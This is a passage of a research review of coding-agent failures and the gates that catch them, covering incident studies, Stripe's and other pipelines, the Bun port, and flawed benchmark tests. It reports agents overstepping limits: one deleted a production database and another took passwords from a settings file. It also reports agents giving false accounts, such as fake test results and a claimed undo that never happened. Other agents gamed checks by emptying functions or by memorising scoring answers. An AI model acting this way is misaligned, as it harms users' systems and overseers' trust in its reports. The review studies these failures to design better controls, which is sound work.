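The study calls the last type "deception", a label that describes the agent's output, not its intent. A separate category of 53 incidents covers forged evidence, such as a fake test log.

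Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. They recorded data loss in 170 and a security breach in 101. Over 65% of the incidents occurred while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up a system.

They also state that the three most common types account for most of the failures. The published counts don't establish this, because the types overlap. The three would cover 40% of incidents if every destructive act and every access bypass also broke an instruction, and 83% if there were no overlap.

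The way the researchers selected incidents is a bigger problem for the claim about over-autonomy. They excluded ordinary bugs that had no wider effect on the user's systems, which removed most plain faulty code, so the collection can't show that over-autonomy is more common than faulty code. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than a badly written function, and many of the incidents come from a few popular tools. The collection is useful for learning what severe failures look like, but it can't show how often they happen.

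Al Hasan and Biswas support their statement that risk scales with autonomy by comparing types of task. Of the reported failures, 65.1% in bug fixing and 68.4% in setup and configuration were of high or critical severity, compared with less than half in documentation and optimisation. However, they acknowledge that their data can't be used to estimate the chance of failure for each type of task.

The tasks differ mainly in what the agent can change. The comparison therefore supports limits on access, but it offers little evidence on whether fixed code should determine the order of the work.

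### Meta's records and an attempt at automatic correction

Data from inside a company avoid some of these selection problems because they include sessions that nobody complained about. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, examined about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use of Meta's coding agent. They read several hundred sessions that engineers had marked with a "Dislike" button, defined four kinds of misbehaviour from them, and then had a language model look for these in a random sample.

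| Misbehaviour | Share of all sessions | Share of sessions with any misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% | 55% |
| Failed repeatedly at using a tool | 14.02% | 48% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.62% | 23% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% | 18% |

At least one of the four categories appeared in 29.2% of sessions. The last column is calculated from the published counts to make comparison with Tang and colleagues easier. As in their results, unrequested changes were fairly uncommon and unfollowed instructions were the most common category. But this category is even broader than Tang and colleagues' broken constraints. It includes answers that left out a key detail or were only loosely related to the question, neither of which involves an agent doing too much. Faulty code wasn't one of the four categories, so we can't tell from these figures whether over-autonomy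 was more common than plain coding errors.

A newer model reduced some failures but not others. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of sessions, compared with 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unrequested changes fell from 6.55% to 5.2%, but loops rose from 2.18% to 3.59%. Tool failures hardly changed.

Nanda and colleagues used these categories to build Wink, a second model that checks the record of the agent's session for misbehaviour at regular intervals while the agent works. If it finds any, it adds a hidden note to the conversation with instructions for getting back on course. For instance, when an agent began to read code by hand instead of using the code review tool it had been asked to use, Wink added an instruction to run the tool. Wink never makes the agent wait, so it can give advice but can't block an action as a gate would.

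A model classified the agent as having recovered in 90.93% of the sessions that needed one note and 79.07% of those that needed several. These rates overstate how much the notes helped, because Nanda and colleagues saw that some agents had already recovered by the time a delayed note arrived. Nobody knows how many would have recovered without any note.

Wink's measured benefits were more modest in comparisons with a control group. It flagged misbehaviour in 15.14% of its checks when it could send notes, compared with 18.61% when it only monitored. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, the notes reduced engineer interventions per session by 4.2% and token use by 5.3%. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%.

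In a sample of sessions where the agent didn't recover, the most common reason was that it ignored the note (37%). A program that refuses a forbidden edit doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. But most of what Wink corrects, such as a wrong argument to a tool, isn't something anyone would think to forbid. Repairing these small errors may help engineers more than preventing unrequested changes, since tool failures occurred in twice as many sessions as unrequested changes did.

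### Loops and timeouts at Amazon

An article by AAIF, a Linux Foundation group for AI agents, reports that Amazon audited more than 6,000 failed agent runs and found that endless loops and timeouts caused nearly a third of the failures. The article doesn't cite a paper, though it lists a talk on the subject that Han Xu of Amazon is due to give at a conference in late October 2026. The figure is therefore second-hand, and it is hard to interpret because the article doesn't explain which tasks the agents had or how Amazon classified the failures.

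The claim that over-autonomy dominates is at least plausible, because Zhao and colleagues attributed 35% of unsuccessful benchmark runs to a lack of progress or an exhausted budget. Whether such failures count as over-autonomy depends on the kind of autonomy in question. A looping agent is free to decide when to stop and has used that freedom badly, but it hasn't exceeded its permissions or done anything unrequested. A retry budget would end the loop and save money, but it wouldn't fix the bug the agent was stuck on.

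### Four incidents and the gates that might have stopped them

The four individual incidents below, all from 2025, show more clearly what each kind of gate can do. Three come from users' reports in issue trackers, and nobody outside those projects seems to have verified these reports.

The best-known failure is an agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025, which Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite. In Navneet and Chandra's fuller account, the agent came from Replit, and the user had repeated an instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent also created 4,000 fictional users and false test results. Navneet and Chandra blame the surrounding system as much as the agent, because an experimental tool had direct access to production, its permissions were far too broad, and no person had to approve critical operations.

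Separate credentials for development and production would have prevented the deletion, and so would an approval step before any destructive command. A review of the finished code would not have helped, because the agent could delete the data without merging anything. A fixed sequence of stages would not have helped either if one of the stages had still had access to the production password.

Another developer told Claude Code to add code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. The agent then reported that it had undone the change when it hadn't. It also added a software library that didn't work in the service's hosting environment, which crashed the service until the developer restored the previous version.

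A changed-file check would have caught both the forbidden edit and the false report, because it doesn't rely on what the agent reports. The library was new code, as the developer had requested, so it broke no rule about files. Only a trial run in a copy of the hosting environment would have revealed the fault. The agent both disobeyed an instruction and made an ordinary engineering mistake, and the two failures needed different gates.

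In a third case, an agent investigating why a web service rejected its requests searched the developer's computer for passwords. It found some in a settings file and put them in a request, which exposed them in an outside company's logs. No gate at the end of a stage could have prevented this, because the harm happened while the agent was still working and left no trace in the code. Preventing it would have required an environment without the passwords or a harness that blocked access to the file.

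The last incident involved no prohibition. A developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated several existing services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A program could have compared the estimated price with a spending limit before the agent created anything. But somebody would have had to think of setting a limit, and the developer evidently hadn't expected to need one.

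Three of these four incidents involved an agent that crossed a limit or used access it shouldn't have had, and the fourth involved a choice that somebody should have checked. This is partly because people write about incidents of this kind. A subtly wrong calculation that reaches customers may cost more than $2,400 without anyone tracing it to an agent.

### In which senses the claim holds

The claim that over-autonomy is the most frequent failure is wrong on the available evidence if over-autonomy means taking unrequested actions. Such actions appear in about a tenth of developers' complaints and in under 7% of sessions at Meta. The claim has much better support if it covers every case where an agent breaks an instruction, since these cases are the largest category in all three studies. They are still a minority of developers' complaints, though, and some of them are unrelated to agents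 having too much freedom.

The claim that over-autonomy causes the worst harm is plausible but unproven. Most of the 11 episodes with lasting damage involved an agent that exceeded its authority, and the issue trackers contain many more such cases. But 11 episodes are too few to rely on, and the issue trackers overrepresent dramatic failures. Faulty code was at least as important as over-autonomy in causing damage that people could easily reverse.

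The evidence also gives mixed support to the prediction that permissions and approvals would prevent more failures than better tests. They would probably prevent more disasters. It's less clear that they would prevent more failures overall, because many of the instructions that agents broke were about things a program can't easily check, such as how the agent should work with the developer.

### Failures that a pipeline would not address

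False reports are a better target for a pipeline than over-autonomy. They appear in 22.58% of developers' complaints, and often the agent claims that something works when the next test shows that it doesn't. Most of these claims lose their effect if a controller runs the tests itself and ignores the agent's report, and an agent loop can include the same check.

Misread requests are harder to deal with. A specification stage helps only if a person who knows what the software should do reads the specification before the agent continues. A second model may misread the request in the same way and approve the specification.

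A fixed order of stages could make misdiagnosis worse. In 41% of the cases where an agent misunderstood the technical problem, it had acted before gathering enough information about the project. A separate stage for finding the fault might slow the agent down, but a pipeline that can't return to that stage, such as Agentless, couldn't correct a wrong diagnosis.

Faulty code gets through whenever the tests don't cover the fault. More permission checks won't prevent this, and smaller stages will help only if each one has a test that can fail. In Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, one agent got past a type error by commenting out the code that checked the data. A changed-file check would have passed this edit if the file was on the allowed list, so only a test of the data check or a careful reviewer would have caught it.

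Some of the constraints that agents broke in the session logs were developers' requests to stop asking for confirmation. A pipeline that requires a person's approval at every stage would add to these interruptions, so its designer has to reserve approvals for the few actions that are hard to undo.

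## Pipelines observed in working software organisations

Organisations that publicly describe their coding agents usually require a person's approval only at the merge, after the agent has written a change and the automated tests have run. Their accounts can show how a design is arranged and that it works at a certain scale. But nearly all of these accounts come from the design's builders, who rarely compare it with another way of doing the same work.

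### Who may change the pipeline

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) divides the decisions in CI/CD into two kinds. An agent with *data-plane authority* can act within one run of the pipeline, for instance by writing a patch or rerunning a test. An agent with *control-plane authority* can change the pipeline itself, including its configuration, deployment rules and approval gates. An agent that corrects the mug shop's rounding needs only data-plane authority. If it also changed the settings so that developers could merge patches with failing tests, it would be using control-plane authority, and the change would affect every later patch.

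The paper covers research prototypes and commercial products, including those of GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google. Nx's Self-Healing CI, a typical product, watches for failed builds, generates a repair and submits it as a pull request. None of the systems let an agent change deployment policies, approval gates, rollback thresholds or workflow definitions without a person's approval.

Barnes and colleagues chose examples rather than doing a systematic review. They relied partly on vendors' documents, which they warn may be incomplete or influenced by marketing. A company that lets an agent adjust its release rules might not advertise it, so the finding describes what organisations are willing to document.

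None of the systems had safety constraints that would hold without the surrounding pull requests, permissions and policy gates, so an agent in such a system is only as safe as those controls. The paper also warns that an agent's authority could grow in small steps that each look reasonable on their own. A team might let an agent write patches, then edit workflow files, then adjust a deployment threshold.

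Tests don't fit clearly into this scheme, because an agent that loosens a test in a patch weakens a gate without changing the pipeline's settings.

### Stripe's Minions

The payments company Stripe has one of the best-known pipelines in commercial use. Its coding agents, called minions, work on the company's code without supervision. According to *Minions*, a two-part account by the engineer Alistair Gray, this code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year and uses many in-house libraries that language models don't know.

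An engineer usually starts a minion by tagging it in a discussion on Slack, a workplace chat service. Before the model does anything, fixed code fetches the documents and tickets behind any links that look relevant. The run then follows a *blueprint*, a workflow written in code whose steps are either ordinary code or agent loops:

1. An agent loop writes the change. It has wide latitude in how it does so.
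2. Fixed code runs a selection of linters, programs that look for common mistakes and breaches of style, until the change is ready to submit.
3. Fixed code sends the change to CI, which picks the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. Some failures have an automatic fix, which fixed code applies.
4. If other tests fail, an agent loop gets one chance to repair the change, and CI runs again.
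5. The work returns to the engineer, whatever the result of the second CI run.

An engineer who likes the result opens a pull request and asks a colleague to review it. Stripe stops at two CI runs because each one takes time and money, and it expects diminishing returns from further attempts. The earlier arithmetic on retries also supports a low limit, but Stripe doesn't report how often the second attempt succeeds.

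Minions have a lot of freedom within the agent steps and never ask for confirmation. Stripe allows this because each minion works on an isolated machine with no access to real customer data, production services or the open internet. A minion therefore couldn't delete a production database the way Replit's agent did. Stripe built these machines for its human engineers before coding agents existed, so much of the safety comes from infrastructure that a smaller company might not have.

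By the second part of the account, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that were written entirely by minions and reviewed by people. *Inside the Software Factory*, a profile of Stripe by the software vendor Port, dates this figure to February 2026 and puts it at 1,000 ten days earlier.

The count doesn't show how many runs engineers started. If they started 1,500 a week, 87% would have led to a merge without human edits, but with 5,000 a week, only 26% would have. The count also excludes work that a minion began and an engineer finished by hand. Stripe considers such unfinished work an excellent starting point, so the count may understate the minions' usefulness as well as their failures.

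The count also does not indicate how difficult the changes were. Engineers use minions for many small jobs, such as repairing tests that fail at random. In Stripe's *Developer keynote*, a presenter had a minion remove a "public preview" badge from a documentation page. Stripe has published the number of tools available to its agents and the size of its test suite, but not how many minion changes it later reverted or how many defects they caused. It believes that putting models "into contained boxes" makes the whole system more reliable, but gives no measurements to support this.

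Minions are also a fairly small part of Stripe's use of AI. In March, its engineers created more than 57,000 pull requests with help from coding assistants. At 1,300 a week, minions would produce about 5,800 in a 31-day month, or a tenth as many. The comparison is rough because the minion figure counts only merged pull requests, while the other counts all those created. Still, it suggests that Stripe's engineers mostly use agents they can steer, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and send a minority of jobs through the unattended pipeline.

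### A pipeline around an issue tracker

*Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a pipeline's controls. Calboreanu built the pipeline at the Swift Group, a company in Maryland, to work through a backlog of about 1,600 items for an application with 1.29 million lines of code. People and agents see the state of each ticket in Jira, an issue tracker.

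The pipeline has seven "lanes", each of which runs on its own schedule:

| Lane | Runs every | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Hour | Reads planning documents and synchronises the backlog with Jira |
| Audit | 2 hours | Scans the code for problems without changing it |
| Grooming | 4 hours | Removes duplicates and chooses how to fix each item |
| Repair | Hour | Makes changes in a separate copy of the code |
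| Monitoring | 2 hours | Looks for stalled jobs, forgotten tickets and lost connections |
| Quality gate | 2 hours | Runs the build, tests and security checks, then posts the results |
| Specification check | 4 hours | Compares the reference documents with the code |

Fixed rules keep agents from interfering with each other. An agent must move a ticket from "To Do" to "In Progress" before it reads any code, and if the move fails, it picks another ticket. Work that fails the quality gate goes back to "To Do", so it must go through grooming again.

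The repair lane draws on about 120 approved plans. Each plan states when it can start, which checks must pass and when to involve a person. An ordinary repair run has a 45-minute limit. A change of more than 200 lines always needs a human reviewer. If the code changes during a check that should only read it, the controller rejects the result and requests a manual review.

The system decides how much freedom to allow with a score that compares the text of two items:

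```
s = 0.6 × (similarity of the two texts as sequences)
  + 0.4 × (share of words that appear in both)
```

An item in an approved category may go as far as a merge without a person if it scores at least 0.83. If it scores between 0.50 and 0.83, a person reviews it, and below 0.50 it returns to intake. For example, a sequence similarity of 0.90 and a word overlap of 0.70 give a score of 0.82, so a person would have to review the item.

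This is a weak basis for deciding whether an agent can act alone, because the score measures whether two descriptions look alike, not whether a repair is correct. Two tickets about rounding in the mug shop could be almost identical even if one required a change to the basket and the other to the receipt. The later tests and security checks have to catch any incorrect repairs.

When a run fails, the system has six ways to recover:

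1. It discards the separate copy of the code and tries again.
2. It resumes from the last checkpoint in its records.
3. It waits before each further attempt, doubling the wait up to a maximum and varying it by up to 10%.
4. After three failures in a row, a "circuit breaker" escalates the problem.
5. It marks the job as stalled and keeps the evidence for a person to examine.
6. If Jira was unavailable, it saves the updates and sends them in batches of up to 20 once the connection returns.

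In the paper's headline result, all 152 runs in the first evaluation succeeded, meaning that none ended in a state from which the system couldn't recover (95% confidence interval for the success rate, 97.6% to 100%). A run could meet that standard without fixing anything. Over the same period, the system recorded 38 Jira updates on 30 issues, and the paper doesn't give a resolution rate for the backlog.

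Calboreanu classes six of ten security tickets as autonomous, two as manual and two as settled by a policy decision. However, people wrote the code changes for two of the six, and the pipeline only assigned and verified the work. The other four required only running a tool and reading its output. These results are evidence that the pipeline can coordinate and check routine work, but they don't show a model repairing code by itself.

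The paper also describes a later version of the system than the one it evaluated. After the 152 runs, Calboreanu moved from nightly batches to the hourly and two-hourly schedule, cut the number of lanes from eleven to seven, and switched from GPT-5.4 to Claude. The rule that stops two agents from taking the same ticket hadn't been tested with agents actually competing for tickets, and the procedure for Jira outages hadn't been tested in a real outage. There was no control group, so we can't tell whether the same engineers would have cleared more tickets with an ordinary agent loop.

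The controls are themselves a large program of 12,661 lines of Python and 6,907 lines of prompts. Two engineers from the company reviewed them in three rounds and recorded 51 findings, four of them critical. The paper describes these findings partly as planted vulnerabilities, so it's unclear how many were genuine faults. Even so, fixes from the first round exposed new weaknesses in the second, so teams have to maintain and debug a pipeline like any other software.

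### One operator and six projects

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a much smaller operation. Hua alone built, runs and evaluates System F, a pipeline that serves six projects, mostly in healthcare and elderly care. The pipeline can use any of three coding agents. Fixed code schedules their runs, prevents conflicts over shared machines and checks the results.

System F's most unusual gate runs outside the agent's environment. A separate host runs the checks and issues a signed receipt that identifies the exact version of the code and the environment it tested. The receipt becomes invalid if the code changes, and expires within an hour even if it doesn't. In trials, the system rejected receipts that were altered, expired or issued for a different version of the code.

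However, the host uses the same machine and user account for checking and publishing, and the scheduler holds an administrator's credentials, so a serious intruder could get in. Hua has no data on how many false passes the receipts have prevented in real work.

In the study's one direct comparison with a freer system, System F and a general-purpose desktop agent each used the same model to fix a fault that left a "clarification needed" message on the screen after the user had answered. Hua wrote 35 checks for the server code and 38 for the interface before either fix arrived. The original program failed 18 of the server checks and 32 of the interface checks. Both fixes passed every check, but one fixed version still displayed the message in a situation the checks didn't cover. The systems tied on a single fault with one attempt each, so the comparison can't show that either design is better.

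Hua's other experiment compared two ways of running the same agent, with 24 runs each, and found that they fixed faults equally well. The preparation may be more useful to other researchers than the result. In a trial batch, one version had inherited the user's settings and the other had not. A bug in the grading program then caused some of the work to be misjudged. Hua discarded the trial batch, corrected the grader, regraded 40 runs and repeated eight. Uncorrected, these errors could easily have looked like a difference between the two versions.

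### More freedom, with less documentation

Some organisations claim to have gone further. Hua relays reports that StrongDM, a security company, runs a software factory in which people neither write nor review the code. According to second-hand accounts cited by Hua, the company relies on test scenarios withheld from the agents. Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests to agents, although their share of its code may differ. Hua cites these claims as examples of what the industry is attempting, not as evidence that the attempts work.

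If the StrongDM account is accurate, the company has removed a human approval step that nearly all the systems in Barnes and colleagues' paper kept. That wouldn't contradict the paper's main finding, because an agent could merge its own code and still be unable to change the deployment rules.

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is much better documented. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig and a long history of crashes and memory leaks, many of which Rust's compiler can prevent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner had a commercial interest in the outcome. He also used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 that other developers didn't have.

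### How the port of Bun worked

The port took 11 days in May 2026 and used about 50 "dynamic workflows", a feature of Claude Code in which a program launches and coordinates many agents. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Each workflow took an item from a list, such as a file to translate, and gave it to one agent. Two more agents reviewed the result. They saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent applied their corrections.

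The work went through these steps:

| Step | Amount of work | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A translation guide and a table of how long each piece of data should last | Model reviewers and Sumner |
| Trial | 3 files | Two model reviewers per file |
| Translation | 1,448 files | Two model reviewers per file |
| Compilation | About 16,000 errors | The Rust compiler, then two model reviewers |
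| First runs | Each of Bun's main commands | The command had to work |
| Tests on one machine | Batches of about 100 test files | The tests, then two model reviewers |
| Tests in CI | 972 failing test files, down to 23 in two days and then to none | The full test suite on six platforms |

Sumner prohibited compilation during the translation step, so none of the code worked when that step ended. Going that long without a check makes sense if each check is slow, as in the earlier calculation, and here dozens of agents also shared a machine.

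The port had more structure than a single agent loop but less than a fixed-sequence pipeline. Within a workflow, code controlled which item came next and who reviewed it. Sumner decided which workflow to run next, and he had Claude write and edit the workflows as he found problems. Under Barnes and colleagues' division, Claude was therefore changing its own control plane, although on Sumner's instructions.

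Several of those problems arose because agents had too much freedom over shared files. About two minutes into the main translation, one agent set aside the uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another restored some of them, and a third ran a command that discards such changes. Sumner had Claude add instructions prohibiting these commands, and the translation continued.

Later, the agents got past the compiler by emptying functions that wouldn't compile. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

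Instructions were not enough when the agents began to run the tests, some of which start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes of data. Sumner used the operating system to limit each run's memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The reviewers caught some serious mistakes. In one case, new code that had compiled without errors freed a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, then freed it again. But Sumner doesn't report how much work the reviewers rejected or how often they were wrong, so we can't tell how many of the faults they caught would have caused a test to fail later.

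The test suite was probably the most important gate. On one of the Linux systems, it contained 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against the Rust version without translation. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them. Few companies that want to replace an old program have tests this thorough, and a team without them couldn't expect the same result from the same workflows.

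Sumner merged just over a million new lines after two model reviewers had checked every line and the full test suite had passed on every platform. He had read much of the code himself, but mostly he checked whether the reviewers were catching differences between the original and the Rust port. He then found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. One came from a line that Rust includes in debug builds but leaves out of release builds. In another, an agent had used a placeholder value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

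Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only those that people had found by July. By then the Rust version had reached many users, because Claude Code had included it since mid-June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic had shipped it by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, but his check doesn't measure the new version's quality.

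Sumner says the model usage cost about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the work by hand. He adds that Bun would never have spent a year on it, so the realistic alternative was to keep repairing the Zig version. His estimate of the manual work is plausible but untested. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time and the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review.

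### What a comparison group would add

The port of Bun shows that agents in staged workflows can translate a very large program, at least with a strong model, an excellent test suite and an expert in charge. It can't show which of these mattered most. A single agent loop that had to pass the same tests might have failed or finished more cheaply.

Stripe's volume raises the same difficulty. Its pipeline works well enough for engineers to keep using it, but a simpler loop on the same isolated machines might produce as many good changes. Published accounts also overrepresent success, since companies have little reason to write in detail about pipelines they abandoned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 100 records from practitioners and 164 scholarly works and finds that improving one part of a system often fails to improve the final result. For example, a rise in merged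 pull requests might not improve the software if it also led to more defects.

The reports are more informative about design habits. Stripe, the Swift Group and Hua all run checks in ordinary code that the agent can't skip, and all keep the agent's workspace separate from the most important systems. Sumner started with instructions and switched to enforced limits when the instructions failed. The builders worked on very different problems, so their use of similar controls is some evidence that these controls are worth having. It is much weaker evidence for any particular order of stages, because the four systems divide their work quite differently.

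Stripe could use its existing system to compare its current blueprint with a plain agent loop, assigning suitable tickets at random to each and keeping the model, machine, tools and tests the same. At its reported rate, four weeks would produce about 5,200 merged changes. If each design produced half of them, that would usually be enough to distinguish a 4% rate of changes later reverted by engineers from a 6% rate. The experiment would also need to measure abandoned runs, the cost of each merged change and the time people spend reviewing, since reviewers have limited capacity and a design that produces more pull requests could give them more to reject.

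## Studies of whether gates catch bad work

To work out what a gate adds, a team needs its false-accept and false-reject rates. Studies often instead report the share of accepted work that turns out to be wrong. That share also depends on the quality of the work before the check, so it can be low even with a weak gate if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose these tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had a fault in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

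In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required one particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that wasn't in the task description. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three bugs although the description includes only one.

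The 59.4% covers only tasks that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions were bound to be common among these, because such tests make a task look hard. If none of the other 362 tasks has such a fault, the figure for the whole benchmark is 16%, which is still a lot given that developers had already screened it for these faults.

Narrow tests can also favour a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly require. The model's reasoning mentioned the version of Django that had introduced the parameter.

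OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well.

Agents in a working repository should have less trouble with narrow tests, because they can usually read the tests and see which names to use. Reading the tests doesn't help when a test is wrong, as in the mug shop, where the old test required a rounding rule that the shop didn't use.

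### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and would have refused to merge about half of those that passed, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

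Maintainers sometimes reject good patches, so the researchers mixed in human-written patches and used the results to adjust for this. Roughly half of the passing patches were still unacceptable after the adjustment.

The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to do the main job, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study. Better tests could catch the last two but would do little about poor code quality, since badly organised code can still work correctly.

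According to the same summary, the maintainers' merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. For example, if 48 of 100 patches pass the tests, the maintainers would merge 24 of those 48. If they would also reject all 52 patches that failed, the tests accepted 24 of 76 unacceptable patches, a false-accept rate of 32%, and passing the tests multiplied a patch's odds of being good by about 3.2. But if narrow tests had rejected ten good patches, the odds would be multiplied by only about 1.9. Both figures are well below the 4.75 for the good gate in the earlier calculations.

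These numbers are rough, and they describe patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Some rejected patches might have needed only a small correction, so the study shows that passing tests isn't enough for a merge, but it doesn't show that the agents couldn't have produced an acceptable patch.

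### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker is a much stricter gate than a test suite. Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, while a checker such as Lean verifies every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. But it doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the intended one.

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often gates missed bad work in a pipeline they built to translate a numerical methods textbook into Lean and prove its results. A planner model chose each task, a worker model wrote the proofs and an evaluator model scored the progress. Fixed code accepted changes only if they compiled, stayed within the planned scope and didn't increase the number of unfinished proofs. None of these gates compared the formal statements with the textbook.

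The pipeline produced complete proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements. A model judge then compared 95 of the formal statements, including a few without complete proofs, with the originals and found that 40 (42%) failed to capture the original meaning. One theorem in the book covers square matrices of any size, but the pipeline proved it only for sizes one to seven, as seven separate statements. Other formal statements added a condition that wasn't in the book or covered only part of a definition.

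Two of the researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. If a fifth of all rejections were mistaken, about a third of the statements would still be wrong. But the check was small, and finding no errors in ten acceptances is compatible with a true error rate of one in four among them.

Meek and colleagues also audited the published output of two other systems. The judge rejected 18% of the statements from RepoProver and 25% of those from M2F. The M2F figure is a poor measure of faithfulness to the source, because for nearly all of M2F's statements the judge had only M2F's own description to compare with.

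The same problem can affect software. Someone could correctly prove that the mug shop's basket always takes 10% off the whole order and rounds once, and customers would still see a different total on the receipt. A formal check is useful when the specification is right and the implementation is difficult, but someone has to check the specification separately.

### Agents that memorise the answers

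Agents can also learn to pass a gate without doing the job. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, observed this while improving their own product, which checks whether people have memorised passages of the Quran. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses in a rough transcript of a recitation and splits the text by verse.

Claude Code and Codex each ran the same unattended loop three times, starting from an empty program. In each round, the agent changed the program, ran a fixed scoring script on 258 recordings and kept the change if the score improved. Each run was limited to 30 rounds and one hour. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better. An empty program scored 2.

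Codex's average score was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. Both found the same basic method, and Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 rounds. Codex kept going and gained much of its final lead by memorising answers. One of its programs contained an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to the correct verse.

Every verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers could count the numbers written directly into each program. Codex's three programs contained between 19 and 41, and Claude Code's contained none. The count may include a few legitimate constants, but not enough to explain the difference.

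The agents couldn't edit the scoring script, so they couldn't cheat by loosening a failing test, as Liu and colleagues saw a model do. That protection wasn't enough, because the script printed the correct verse numbers whenever a program got them wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers withheld 107 recordings from the agents for a final test, removed the correct answers from the error reports, told both agents about the hidden test, and gave each run a fresh copy of the project. Codex's programs no longer contained any memorised verse numbers. On the unseen recordings, Codex's average error in finding and splitting verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, so its underlying method was at least as good.

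Codex did worse on the full score (0.251 against 0.121, where lower is better) because one of its programs mistook a recording of something else for a recitation. The hidden set had only two recordings that weren't recitations, so this one mistake added 0.5 to that program's score.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes ended the memorising. Three runs of each agent on one task also can't show that Codex generally cheats and Claude Code doesn't. Askarbekuly and colleagues cite another benchmark, EvilGenie, in which both agents gamed the tests.

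The fresh copies were a response to unexpected leaks. One Codex run used the project's shared history to read a solution that Claude Code was still working on. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its permanent memory. The researchers discarded and repeated the contaminated runs.

A delivery pipeline could take the same precautions, with one set of tests that the agent can run and another that only the controller can run. But hidden tests lose their value if the controller reports the results after every attempt, because the agent learns a little more about the tests from each report. The researchers avoided this by scoring the hidden recordings only after each run had finished. A pipeline that allows retries could reserve a separate set of tests for the final check and send any failure on those tests to a person.

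### Models as judges

The simplest model judge is the agent itself, deciding whether its work is ready. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs by four models, one of which submitted work every time but solved the task in only 44% of its runs. Submitting isn't quite the same as claiming success, but a pipeline that treated this model's decision to submit as an exit check would have let through all of its bad work.

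A separate judge can do better, but it can agree with experts 90% of the time and still have a false-accept rate of 50%. Jarmak gives an example of two graders who review the same 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail five, and each passes five that the other fails. If one grader is an expert who is always right, the other has accepted five of the ten bad items. High agreement can easily hide false accepts when most of the work is good, because a judge can then agree with the expert on most items just by passing nearly everything.

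Meek and colleagues' results show how much two judges can differ on the same work. Besides the direct comparison, they had a model translate each formal statement back into ordinary language, and a judge from a different model family compared that translation with the textbook. The two methods agreed on 72.6% of the 95 statements. The published counts imply that both methods rejected 26 statements and that they disagreed on another 26.

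The two methods rejected similar numbers of statements, 40 and 38, but often disagreed about which ones were wrong. At least one method was wrong each time they disagreed, so their error rates average at least 14%. Some of those errors may have come from the back-translation.

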